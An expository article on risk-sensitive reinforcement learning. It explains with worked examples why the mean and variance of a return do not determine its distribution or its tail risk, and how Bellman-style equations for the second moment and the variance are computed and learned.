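# Variance and full return distributions in reinforcement learning: why matching mean and variance does not fix the outcome distribution

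## Returns, risk and what a learning agent usually estimates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (a board position, say, or a robot's location and speed), takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

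The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Because chance plays a part, the total differs from one run to the next. Most algorithms estimate the average total and choose actions that raise it. Others also estimate the variance of the total, or its whole distribution, for applications where a rare disaster matters more than a slightly better average.

### The return as a random quantity

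The *return*, written Z, is the total reward from a given point on, with later rewards usually discounted:

Z = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if two steps later. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, give several reasons for discounting. Discounting expresses a preference for earlier rewards, can represent the chance that the process stops at an unknown time, and generally reduces the error and variance that distant rewards add to the estimates.

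A delivery robot makes two moves. The first takes it to the top of a ramp and uses energy, for a reward of −1. On the ramp, it delivers its parcel nine times in ten, for a reward of 10, and falls one time in ten, for a reward of −20. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 9 = 8 on a good run and −1 − 18 = −19 on a bad one. Both runs have the same policy and starting point. The *return distribution* lists the possible returns with their probabilities, here 8 with probability 0.9 and −19 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 5.3, a return the robot never gets. Modelling only the expected return "hides this intrinsic randomness" (Munos, 2019, *Distributional-RL*).

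### Estimating the mean

The mean return from a state s under a fixed policy is the state's *value*, V(s). Values at neighbouring states obey the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[R + γV(S′)]

Here E stands for the average over chance, R for the next reward and S′ for the next state. For the robot, the value at the ramp is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so the value at the start is −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3, the same figure as before. The second step uses only the mean at the ramp, without separately tracking the fall or its probability. This is why the equation takes little computation and also why it does not measure risk.

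A learning agent does not know the probabilities and has to work from experience. Temporal-difference learning does this by nudging the estimate for one state towards the observed reward plus the agent's own estimate for the next state:

new V(s) = old V(s) + step size × [r + γV(s′) − old V(s)]

The bracket is the temporal-difference error. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, illustrates the method with a drive home, where the rewards are minutes and there is no discounting. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later the driver is stuck behind a slow truck and expects another 10. The new target for the highway exit is 10 + 10 = 20 minutes, so the error is 5, and a step size of ½ raises the estimate from 15 to 17.5. The driver can make this correction while still behind the truck. A Monte Carlo method needs the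 complete return, so it can't update the estimate until the driver gets home. The drive from the exit took 23 minutes, so with the same step size this method would raise the estimate by 4, to 19.

The textbook adds that a revision of 4 minutes is probably too large, since the truck was "probably just an unlucky break". With small steps, such breaks average out over many drives, and the estimate settles near the mean. V does not show separately how often a truck turns up or how late the driver is when one does.

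### Variance, quantiles and CVaR for ten returns

Suppose that ten runs of some policy gave these returns, in order of size:

−10, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12

Each return has probability one tenth in these calculations. The returns sum to 60, so their mean is 6. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. The squared distances sum to 360, so the variance is 36 and the *standard deviation*, its square root, is 6. The return of −10 contributes 256 of the 360. Squaring removes the sign, so a return of 22, which is also 16 away from the mean, would have contributed the same amount.

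A *quantile* is the value below which a stated fraction of outcomes falls. In a short list, more than one value can fit this description. Here, any number between 3 and 4 separates the worst two returns from the other eight. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) defines the lower α-quantile as the smallest value x for which the probability of an outcome at or below x is at least α. The 20% quantile of the list is then 3. It would still be 3 if the worst return were −1,000, because the quantile does not depend on how far the tail extends below it.

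*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, does depend on the values in the tail. At level α, it is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.2, it is the average of −10 and 3, or −3.5. When only part of an outcome falls within that fraction, Acerbi and Tasche's definition counts only that part. At α = 0.25, the tail holds two and a half of the ten returns, so the return of 4 gets half weight.

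| Summary | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 / 10 | 6 |
| Variance | 360 / 10 | 36 |
| Standard deviation | √36 | 6 |
| 20% quantile | smallest value with two of ten returns at or below it | 3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | worst return alone | −10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | (−10 + 3) / 2 | −3.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | (−10 + 3 + ½ × 4) / 2.5 | −2 |
| CVaR, α = 1 | all ten returns | 6 |

Conventions for CVaR vary, and mixing them up reverses the meaning of a result. Below, α is always the size of the bad tail, which contains the lowest returns or, where harm counts as a cost, the highest costs. With a small α, CVaR covers only the worst cases, and with α = 1 it equals the mean. If we turn the ten returns above into costs by changing their signs, the worst fifth consists of the costs 10 and −3, and CVaR at α = 0.2 is their mean, +3.5. Acerbi and Tasche also change the sign when they report "expected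 shortfall", another name for CVaR, as a loss.

### Chance in the outcome and ignorance of the estimate

The spread of the ten returns is *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning randomness in the outcome itself. An agent that knew every probability in its environment would still face it, just as someone who knows a die is fair still cannot predict the next throw. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the agent's ignorance of the quantities it is estimating, and more data reduces it.

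With the ten independent runs in the list and a standard deviation of 6, the estimated mean is typically off by about 6/√10, or roughly 2. After a thousand runs with the same spread, that error would fall to about 0.2, but the standard deviation of the return would still be 6. The variance of the return measures this remaining, aleatoric uncertainty, not how reliable the agent's estimates are. An agent may know a lot about a state where the variance is high, and one that has rarely visited a state may assign it a small variance and be quite wrong.

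A shortage of data affects tail estimates most. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the average of the worst fraction α of a sample converges to the true CVaR as the sample grows, even when the sample quantile keeps jumping between two values. But with ten runs and α = 0.1, that average is a single return, so one more or one fewer bad run would change it completely.

### Why the mean may not be enough

Two policies can have similar mean returns but very different risks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns either 11 or 0 on a coin flip. An ordinary agent will choose the coin flip because its mean is higher, at 5.5, but many people would prefer the guaranteed 5.

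The disagreement can be much wider than half a point. In Moghimi and colleagues' small grid-world example, one target gives a reward of 70 or 0 with equal chance, and a target farther away gives a guaranteed 20. At γ = 0.8, the gamble has a discounted mean of 17.92 and the guaranteed reward has a discounted value of 4.19, so an agent that maximises the mean heads for the gamble. With the same rewards and discount factor, but under a strongly risk-averse form of exponential utility, which gives much more weight to low returns, the gamble's value is only 0.46 and the guaranteed reward becomes the best of the six targets on the grid.

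Getting every mean right does not help an agent with such a criterion. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. In one example, an action pays +1 or −1 at random at every step, and γ = ½. The return is then spread evenly between −2 and 2, with a mean of 0 and a CVaR of −1.5 at α = 0.25. A model in which the action always pays 0 gets every mean right but shows no risk. Kastner and colleagues prove more generally that matching all the means guarantees good plans only for criteria that are increasing functions of the mean.

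### Writing the dislike of bad outcomes into the reward

A serious reply is that if −20 understates how bad a fall is, the designer should lower the number. With −100 for a fall, the value at the ramp drops from 7 to 9 − 10 = −1 and the value at the start becomes −1.9, so a robot that can earn 0 by staying put will do so. The agent still maximises a mean, so ordinary algorithms work unchanged. The general form of this view is Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

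The reward hypothesis is trivially true for some meanings of "goal". *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is a particular policy with one fixed action per state, a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other is enough. The question is harder when the goal is a set of preferences between uncertain outcomes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove exactly when a per-step reward can represent such preferences. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, one of which, completeness, requires a preference or indifference between every pair of outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that this excludes goals whose parts cannot be compared. Bowling and colleagues also need a fifth axiom, under which adding the same experience before two possible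 futures may shrink the difference between them but may not reverse which is better.

Dislike of a single bad event, such as a fall, fits these conditions easily, but dislike of a bad *total* often does not. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the designer's score is the mean minus λ times the variance, the second plan scores higher when λ exceeds 2. Because the right choice under this plan depends on the first reward, no per-step reward can single out the plan when the state does not record that first reward.

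Skalse and Abate prove a broader result of the same kind. If γ is at least 0.5 and two per-step rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A designer therefore cannot, in general, find a new reward whose total is a curved, risk-averse function of the old total. They note that a designer can build such a reward in some environments, such as a tree in which only one path leads to each state, because the state determines the history. Doing so takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may not produce the same behaviour in a different one.

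Adding the running total to the state solves this problem. Suppose there is no discounting and a designer wants every point below zero to count five times. The designer can set the reward at each step to the change in this adjusted total. A loss of 5 then lowers the adjusted total by 5 if the agent has 10 points, but by 13 if it has 3, because the running total falls to −2, which counts as −10. The rewards add up to the adjusted total, so maximising their mean sum maximises the mean adjusted total, as the designer wanted. *R2L* (2025) uses a related method to maximise the probability of exceeding a set return, by including in the state the amount still to be earned.

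The mean suffices for a large class of goals, those that average some function of the total, as long as the agent can see the running total. It does not suffice for every measure of risk. With the variance-penalised score at λ = 2, for example, a certain 12 scores 12 and a certain 10 scores 10, but a coin flip between them scores 11 − 2 × 1 = 9. An average of a function of the total can never score a coin flip below both of its outcomes.

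Even where the method works, the designer has to decide how bad each possible total is, which is harder than setting a penalty for a fall. Learning can also become more difficult. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes how tracking the accumulated reward lets standard methods handle CVaR but also leads to sparse rewards, which practitioners often address with improvised caps or special training schedules. The running total also has to be kept up after training, as the title of *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) indicates. A learned reward model can replace the real signal, but if it predicts only the expected reward of each step, the total will leave out any random variation in the rewards themselves.

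## Two gambles with the same mean and variance

Variance is the obvious number to add to the mean, but even the two together do not separate these gambles:

- Gamble A pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4.
- Gamble B pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4.

Gamble A gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4. Gamble B gives 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4. Both have a mean of 1.5. In each, the likelier outcome is 0.5 from the mean and the other is 1.5 from it, so the variance is 3/4 × 0.25 + 1/4 × 2.25 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.87. If A and B were the returns of two policies, an agent that maximises the mean minus λ times the variance would score the policies equally at every λ.

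The two gambles have quite different worst outcomes. CVaR at α = 0.25 is 1 for A and 0 for B. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance has a CVaR of about 0.40, which matches neither gamble.

*Skewness* measures the difference in shape. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation, so a long tail of high outcomes makes skewness positive and a long tail of low outcomes makes it negative. Gamble A has a skewness of about +1.15. B is the mirror image of A, so its skewness is about −1.15.

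B is still the better choice for some people. It pays at least 2 three times in four, while A does so only once in four, so someone who needs 2 to pay a bill should take B. Someone who would be ruined by a payoff of 0 should take A.

### Moving risk into the lower tail

*Moment characterization of higher-order risk preferences* (Ebert, 2010) traces the pair to a 1970 paper by Mao and builds it from a starting wealth of 2 and two coin flips. The first flip decides whether 1 is lost, and the second adds or subtracts 1 as noise. In gamble A, the second flip happens only if there was no loss, so the outcome is 1 after a loss and 3 or 1 otherwise. In gamble B, the second flip happens only after a loss, so the outcome is 2 without a loss and 2 or 0 otherwise.

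Menezes and Wang describe the general operation in *The Precautionary Premium and the Risk-Downside Risk Tradeoff*. They start with an even chance of a bad state or a good state and add independent, zero-mean noise to one of the two. Moving the noise from the good state to the bad one leaves the mean and variance unchanged but makes the worst outcomes worse. Menezes, Geiss and Tressler introduced such shifts in 1980 as increases in *downside risk*.

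Their formal definition uses integrals of the distribution functions. It means that, of two distributions with the same mean and variance, the one with more downside risk has an average squared shortfall at least as large below every threshold. The squared shortfall of an outcome z is (t − z)² if z is below the threshold t, and 0 otherwise. At t = 1 the average is 0 for A and 0.25 for B. At t = 2 it is 0.75 for A and 1 for B, and from t = 3 upwards the two averages are equal.

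Menezes, Geiss and Tressler also showed who dislikes such a shift. If u(x) is the utility of an outcome x, they are the people for whom u has a positive third derivative, a property that economists call *prudence*. For A and B this takes one line of algebra:

E[u(A)] − E[u(B)] = ¼ [u(3) − 3u(2) + 3u(1) − u(0)]

The bracket is the third difference of u, the discrete counterpart of the third derivative. Risk aversion means a negative second derivative, which does not determine the sign of the bracket. Many standard risk-averse utilities, such as the logarithm and the square root, are also prudent, meaning that their third derivative is positive, and therefore favour A.

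Most people seem to agree with them. In *An experimental methodology testing for prudence and third-order preferences* (Ebert and Wiesen, 2009), 72 students in Bonn chose between gambles in eight pairs of this kind, and one decision from the whole experiment was drawn at random and paid out. One pair was A and B with each payoff multiplied by 40 and then lowered by 80. The first gamble, which was positively skewed, lost 40 with probability 3/4 and won 40 otherwise. The second lost 80 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. Across the eight pairs, the students chose the positively skewed gamble 77% of the time.

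Nearly a quarter of the choices were imprudent, so a designer cannot assume that people are prudent. The designer also cannot infer how prudent a person is from how risk-averse they are. Common utility formulas link the two, but Schneider and Sutter (2026) point out in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* that this link does not match the data.

### Limits that follow from the mean and variance

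The mean and variance do limit how bad the outcomes can be. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that a return Z with mean μ and variance σ² falls short of its mean by t or more:

P(Z ≤ μ − t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

The proof uses squared distances from a point μ + c, where c ≥ 0. Their average is σ² + c². Every outcome at or below μ − t has a squared distance of at least (t + c)², so the probability of such outcomes is at most (σ² + c²)/(t + c)². This bound is tightest when c = σ²/t.

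For a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, the probability of a return of 0 or less is therefore at most 0.75/(0.75 + 2.25) = 1/4. This probability is exactly 1/4 for gamble B, zero for gamble A, and about 4% for the Gaussian.

A similar bound holds for CVaR:

CVaR at level α ≥ μ − σ √((1 − α)/α)

If the worst fraction α of outcomes averages d below the mean, the other outcomes must average αd/(1 − α) above it. These two distances alone produce a variance of αd²/(1 − α), and any spread within either group adds more. So d is at most σ√((1 − α)/α), and it reaches that maximum only if all the outcomes within each group are equal. Gamble B has this form at α = 0.25, so its worst quarter averages 1.5 − √0.75 × √3 = 0, the lowest value possible with its mean and variance.

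*Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (Li, 2016) gives the bound for losses and extends it to a broad class of risk measures. The class includes every weighted average of quantiles that gives worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. For each measure, the worst case is the mean loss plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. An agent that knows only the mean and standard deviation of its returns, and wants protection against every distribution that fits them, should therefore rank its policies by μ − kσ. The choice of risk measure affects only k.

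Such protection requires a large margin for rare events. At α = 1%, the worst case lies 9.95 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.67 for a Gaussian. One gamble that reaches this worst case pays about 1.59 with probability 99% and loses about 7.12 with probability 1%. It has the same mean (1.5) and variance (0.75) as A and B.

Infinitely many gambles share the same mean and variance. Ebert and Wiesen prove that exactly one two-outcome gamble exists for any given mean, positive variance and skewness. Their formula for its low outcome matches the CVaR bound when α is the probability of that outcome. Every two-outcome gamble therefore has the worst possible CVaR for its mean and variance at that α, which is 75% for A.

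| Level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | CVaR of the Gaussian | Lowest possible CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0 | −0.81 | −7.12 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | −0.02 | −1.10 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

By CVaR, A is safer below α = 50% and B is safer above it. Any two different distributions with the same mean and variance must show some reversal of this kind. If one had a CVaR at least as high as the other's at every level, its expected utility would be at least as high under every risk-averse utility function, and its variance would be smaller. Which gamble is safer therefore depends on how much of the tail matters.

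### When the two numbers are enough

If the shape of the distribution is already known, its mean and variance fix everything else. This is true of the Gaussian and, more generally, whenever the available distributions are shifted and stretched copies of one another. Chiu (2010), in *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation*, calls this the "location-scale" condition. For a Gaussian return,

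CVaR at level α = μ − σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the α-quantile of the standard bell curve and φ is the height of the curve at that point. At α = 0.25 the factor multiplying σ is 1.27, which gives the 0.40 in the table.

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, use the cost version of this formula to train robots to navigate while keeping the CVaR of their accumulated cost below a limit. They assume the accumulated cost is Gaussian because estimating CVaR from samples takes a lot of computation. If the costs are Gaussian, the formula correctly gives a higher CVaR to the more variable of two policies with equal mean costs. For policies whose returns looked like A and B, it would give 0.40 for both, which is 0.6 too low for A and 0.4 too high for B.

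The mean and variance also determine expected utility when utility is quadratic. If u(x) = x − bx², expected utility is μ − b(μ² + σ²), so a person with this utility is indifferent between A and B. But few people have such preferences. With b = 0.1, for example, utility peaks at a return of 5, and a return of 10 is worth no more than a return of 0.

Harry Markowitz, the economist who founded modern portfolio theory on the mean and variance, did not rest his case on either condition. His defence was that a function of the mean and variance approximates the average of many reasonable utilities well, as long as the outcomes are not too spread out. A common version replaces the utility with a quadratic that matches it near the mean:

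E[u(Z)] ≈ u(μ) + ½ u″(μ) σ²

Suppose someone with logarithmic utility has wealth w and also receives the outcome of either gamble A or gamble B. The table shows the certain payment this person would value as much as each gamble, and the payment the approximation gives.

| Wealth w | Gamble A | Gamble B | Approximation for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
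| 10 | 1.469 | 1.465 | 1.467 |

Markowitz's defence works very well when the person has a wealth of 10, with an error of only about 0.002. It fails for B when the person has no other wealth, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The person would then swap B for any positive payment, but B's approximate value is 1.27. Chiu warns more generally that cutting off the series after a few terms is reasonable only for small risks, and the risk is not small for an agent that might wreck an expensive robot.

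*Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference* (1992) shows that a risk-averse investor with any common utility may prefer a project with a lower mean, a higher variance and a lower positive skewness than the alternative. Investors can prefer the higher variance even when both distributions are smooth, single-peaked and arbitrarily close to Gaussian. Mean and variance are therefore not guaranteed to give the right ranking in general. This does not show that the mistakes are costly, and a person with a wealth of 10 loses almost nothing by confusing A with B.

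### Long sums of rewards

The best reason to expect a Gaussian return is the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent random amounts, none of which dominates the total, is approximately Gaussian even if each amount is not. A return is a sum of rewards, so the theorem may apply.

The Gaussian formula works well for repeated plays of A or B. The total of 100 independent plays has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 8.66. Its CVaR at α = 0.25 is 139.2 for A and 138.9 for B, and the formula gives 139.0. The skewness of the total is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of plays, so its magnitude falls from 1.15 for one play to 0.12 for 100. The far tail usually needs more plays than the middle to become close to Gaussian, so a good fit at α = 0.25 does not guarantee one at α = 0.001.

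Independence also matters, because if a single draw at the start fixes all 100 rewards, the total is 100 times one play of A or B and keeps the skewness of a single play. Something similar happens when a robot takes a wrong turn early and receives lower rewards at every later step as a result.

Discounting also gives more weight to earlier rewards. Suppose the reward at every step is an independent draw of B, and the steps go on forever. With γ = 0.99, the first reward supplies 2% of the variance of the return, and the skewness is −0.11, about the same as for 100 undiscounted plays. With γ = 0.9, the first reward supplies 19% and the skewness is −0.35. With γ = 0.5, the figures are 75% and −0.86. The skewness remains even with infinitely many steps, because the later rewards have too little weight to average it out.

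A heavily discounted return may be far from Gaussian even without skewness. In Kastner and colleagues' example, γ = ½ and the return is evenly spread. The Gaussian formula is nearly right at α = 0.25, giving −1.47 instead of −1.5. At α = 0.01 it gives −3.08, although the return cannot be lower than −2.

The central limit theorem also fails to apply when a run can end early, because a single event then determines how many rewards are summed. For example, a robot can earn 1 point at each of 100 steps, but before each point it has a 1% chance of crashing, which ends the run. About 37% of runs last to the end and score exactly 100, and the rest are spread between 0 and 99. The mean is 62.8 and the standard deviation is 36.1. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation puts 15% of runs above 100 and 4% below 0, though no run can score in either range.

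### Adding more moments

A and B differ in skewness, so an agent could estimate that along with the mean and variance. Together, the mean, variance and skewness carry the same information as the first three *moments*, the averages of Z, Z² and Z³. The agent could also estimate the fourth moment, the fifth and so on.

But for any finite number of moments, two different gambles can match on all of them. A and B come from counting the heads in three fair coin tosses. Given that the count is odd, it is 1 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4, which is gamble A, and the even counts give gamble B in the same way. With n coins, the odd and even counts have the same first n − 1 moments. This is because the gap between their average utilities is proportional to the n-th difference of u, which is zero when u is any power of x below the n-th.

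With five coins, the even count is 0, 2 or 4, with probabilities 1/16, 10/16 and 5/16. The odd count is 1, 3 or 5, with probabilities 5/16, 10/16 and 1/16. Ebert gives the same pair with every outcome lowered by 1. The two distributions have the same first four moments and zero skewness, though neither is symmetric. In the worst sixteenth of cases, the even count is 0 and the odd count is 1.

Matching more moments does narrow the possibilities. With ten coins, the first nine moments agree, and the even count is 0 with probability 1/512. That might satisfy a designer who cares about outcomes as common as one run in ten, but it helps much less with outcomes as rare as one in a thousand.

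Skewness can also mislead as a measure of downside risk. Chiu notes that more downside risk always means a smaller third moment, but that the converse is false. In *Downside Risk Aversion and the Downside Risk Premium*, Zeng and Stapleton asked how much a person would pay to avoid a shift of risk into the lower tail. They tested five proposed measures of how strongly people dislike such shifts, all based on the first three derivatives of utility. For larger gambles, none of the five consistently predicted the payment, and Zeng and Stapleton suspect higher derivatives are responsible.

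Higher moments are also hard to estimate because they depend heavily on a few extreme runs. In the earlier list of ten returns, the return of −10 accounts for 71% of the variance but 97% of the average fourth power of the distance from the mean.

As Ebert notes, Felix Hausdorff proved in 1921 that the full sequence of moments determines a bounded distribution. Returns are bounded whenever the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so the theorem applies to many reinforcement learning problems. However, no agent can store infinitely many moments.

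For unbounded outcomes, even the infinite list may fall short. The statistician Chris Heyde gave the standard example in 1963. Let X be *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows the standard bell curve, and call its density f(x). A second density is

g(x) = f(x) [1 + sin(2π ln x)]

When comparing the k-th moments, substituting ln x = y + k turns the extra term into a constant times the average of sin(2πy) over the bell curve. This average is zero because the positive and negative halves cancel. The two distributions therefore have the same mean, variance and higher whole-number moments. Yet the probability of an outcome below 1 is 50% under f and about 43% under g.

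## Computing the variance of the return

Although the variance doesn't fully describe the return distribution, it is practical to compute because it obeys an equation almost as simple as the Bellman equation for the mean. A program that can compute a policy's mean return can also compute the variance, for roughly twice the work.

### The second moment

The return Z from a state consists of the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state: Z = R + γZ′. Squaring gives

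Z² = R² + 2γRZ′ + γ²Z′²

In a Markov decision process, the return from the next state S′ depends on the past only through S′. The average of Z′ is therefore V(S′), whatever reward the agent has just received, and the middle term averages to 2γR·V(S′). If M(s) is the *second moment*, the average of Z² from state s, then

M(s) = E[R² + 2γR·V(S′) + γ²M(S′)]

and the variance is M(s) − V(s)².

For the delivery robot, the second moment at the ramp is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 400 = 130, and the variance is 130 − 7² = 81. The move to the ramp has a reward of −1, so the second moment at the start is 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 7 + 0.81 × 130 = 93.7. Subtracting the squared mean, 5.3², leaves a variance of 65.61. Calculating the variance directly from the two possible returns, 8 and −19, gives the same result.

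The equation goes back to Sobel's *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes* (1982), which gives formulas for the variance and higher moments of the discounted reward. *Second order optimality in Markov decision chains* (2017) credits Mandl, Jaquette and Sobel with starting this line of research.

V does not depend on M, so a program can solve for V first and then find M by solving a second problem with reward R² + 2γR·V(S′) and discount γ². This second problem has a shorter effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, the discount factors add up to 100, but their squares add up to only about 50. Cubing Z gives a similar equation for the third moment, and higher powers do the same for higher moments, so the first n moments are Bellman closed.

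### An equation for the variance itself

The detour through M is not necessary. The distance of the return from its mean splits into two parts:

Z − V(s) = [R + γV(S′) − V(s)] + γ[Z′ − V(S′)]

The first bracket is the temporal-difference error, δ. The second is the distance of the later return from its own mean, and it averages zero whatever R and S′ turn out to be. When both sides are squared and averaged, the cross term therefore vanishes:

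σ²(s) = E[δ² + γ²σ²(S′)]

This is a Bellman equation with δ² in place of the reward and γ² in place of the discount. Expanding it gives the variance as the average of δ₁² + γ²δ₂² + γ⁴δ₃² + …, so each step contributes the discounted square of the change it makes to the forecast. The robot's first move is certain, so its δ is 0. On the ramp, δ is 3 after a delivery and −27 after a fall, and the average of δ² is 81. The variance at the start is 0.81 × 81 = 65.61, as before.

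Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018) derived this form and turned it into a learning algorithm in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*. They call it the first general Bellman operator for the variance, but a narrower version is much older. *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) restates a theorem of Sobel's that already has γ² as the discount but applies only when the state fully determines the reward. When the reward is random, the scheme must transform the process before applying the theorem.

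### A fair coin at every step

A simple process with random rewards has a single state and runs forever, with a fair coin flip at each step setting the reward to 0 or 1. With discount factor γ = ½, the mean return V satisfies V = ½ + ½V, so V = 1.

R² and 2γR·V each average ½, so the second moment M satisfies M = 1 + ¼M, which gives M = 4/3. The variance is 4/3 − 1 = 1/3.

For the direct form, δ = R + ½ − 1, which is either +½ or −½. Its square is always ¼, so σ² = ¼ + ¼σ², which again gives σ² = 1/3.

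The whole distribution is easy to find as well. The return is R₁ + R₂/2 + R₃/4 + …, which is a number written in binary with a coin flip for each digit. It is therefore uniform on the interval from 0 to 2. (Kastner and colleagues' process with payoffs of +1 and −1 is the same one, stretched and shifted.)

A process that gives a single reward, either 1 + 0.577 or 1 − 0.577 with equal chance, also has a mean return of 1 and a variance of 0.577² ≈ 1/3. But the worst 5% of its returns average 0.42, while the worst 5% of the coin-flip returns lie between 0 and 0.1 and average 0.05. An agent that needs a return of at least 0.4 always gets it from the single reward but misses it one time in five with the repeated coin flips.

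Unlike gambles A and B, these two processes are both symmetric, so an agent that also computed skewness would get zero for each. The equations for V and M are exact here, but they do not determine how large the bad outcomes are.

### Learning the second moment from experience

An agent that does not know the probabilities can learn M in the same way as V, by nudging it towards a target after every step:

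new M(s) = old M(s) + step size × [r² + 2γr·V(s′) + γ²M(s′) − old M(s)]

Storing M in a table takes one extra number per state. Large problems have too many states for a table, so the agent describes each state by a list of features, such as position and speed, and estimates V and M as weighted sums of these features.

*Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2013) shows how to learn both sets of weights together. It covers undiscounted tasks that end, with rewards that depend only on the state. Its first algorithm, a least-squares method, averages products of features and rewards over many runs, solves a set of linear equations for the weights of V, and puts the result into a second set of equations for the weights of M. Its second algorithm adjusts both sets of weights a little after each run.

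Tamar and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge if the policy eventually reaches a terminal state from every state, the runs visit every state with positive probability, and no feature is a linear combination of the others. The second algorithm also needs step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Because M depends on V but V does not depend on M, a distance that weights errors in V heavily enough shrinks with every update. The limit is generally not the true V and M, since the features may be unable to represent them, but its error is at most a constant times the smallest error the features allow.

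They chose M because an equation for the variance "is not linear", and the convergence proof relies on linearity. The direct form is linear in σ² once V is fixed, but the equations for V and σ² together are not linear, because δ² contains products of values.

Tamar and colleagues tested the least-squares method on a simulated pinball maze. The agent pushes a ball around sharp obstacles towards a target, random noise disturbs the ball's speed, and each step carries a penalty of 1. They estimated the standard deviation of the return across the maze from 3,000 runs. For comparison, they calculated the sample variance from 500 runs at each of 2,500 starting points, a total of 1,250,000 runs.

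The saving is large, but the comparison exaggerates it because the plain sampling used each run only for its starting point, not for the places the ball passed on the way. The mean return falls roughly in line with the distance to the target, but the map shows that the standard deviation does not follow this pattern. It is higher in an area near the top of the maze, just before the first turn, than at the point farthest from the target.

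### Negative variances

Computing the variance as the difference between two separate estimates can give a negative value, which is impossible for a true variance. Tamar and colleagues show this with a chain of 30 states in which every step gives a reward of −1. The agent moves towards the end with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3. When they fit V with a straight line and M with a quadratic curve, the estimated variance is negative in the last two states.

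In the last state, the number of steps still to go has a variance of about 13, while in the state farthest from the end, its second moment M is over 5,000. An error of 1% of that second moment would hardly show on a plot of M, but it is enough to make the estimated variance negative near the end of the chain.

To fix this, they require M(s) ≥ V(s)² at chosen states while fitting M. The agent has already fitted V, so each requirement is a linear constraint on the weights of M, and a standard iterative method finds the best weights that satisfy all of them. This makes the variance positive everywhere in the chain.

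Others replace negative estimates with zero. Both remedies correct the sign without making the estimate accurate. For a risk-averse agent, a wrong estimate of zero may be worse than a negative one, because a negative variance is obviously an error, while a variance of zero makes the state look perfectly safe.

### Learning from another policy's data

An agent often has to evaluate one policy with data from another, for example when the new policy is too dangerous to try. It can correct for the difference by multiplying by ρ, the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Ordinary temporal-difference learning may diverge with such data and linear features.

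White and White (2016), in *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning*, therefore developed a gradient version, VTD (variance temporal-difference learning). VTD adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce a single measure of how badly the estimated second moments violate their Bellman equation, counting only the part of the violation that the features can represent. A second set of weights estimates a part of the gradient that cannot be computed from a single sample.

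The correction also changes the quantity being estimated. When each step multiplies the return by ρ, the equation for the second moment contains ρ²γ² instead of γ², and this can be greater than 1. If the new policy always takes an action that the old one takes half the time, ρ is 2 or 0 with equal chance, so ρ² averages 2. The second moment is then infinite for typical rewards once 2γ² reaches 1, at γ ≈ 0.71, even though the actual return under the new policy may have no variance.

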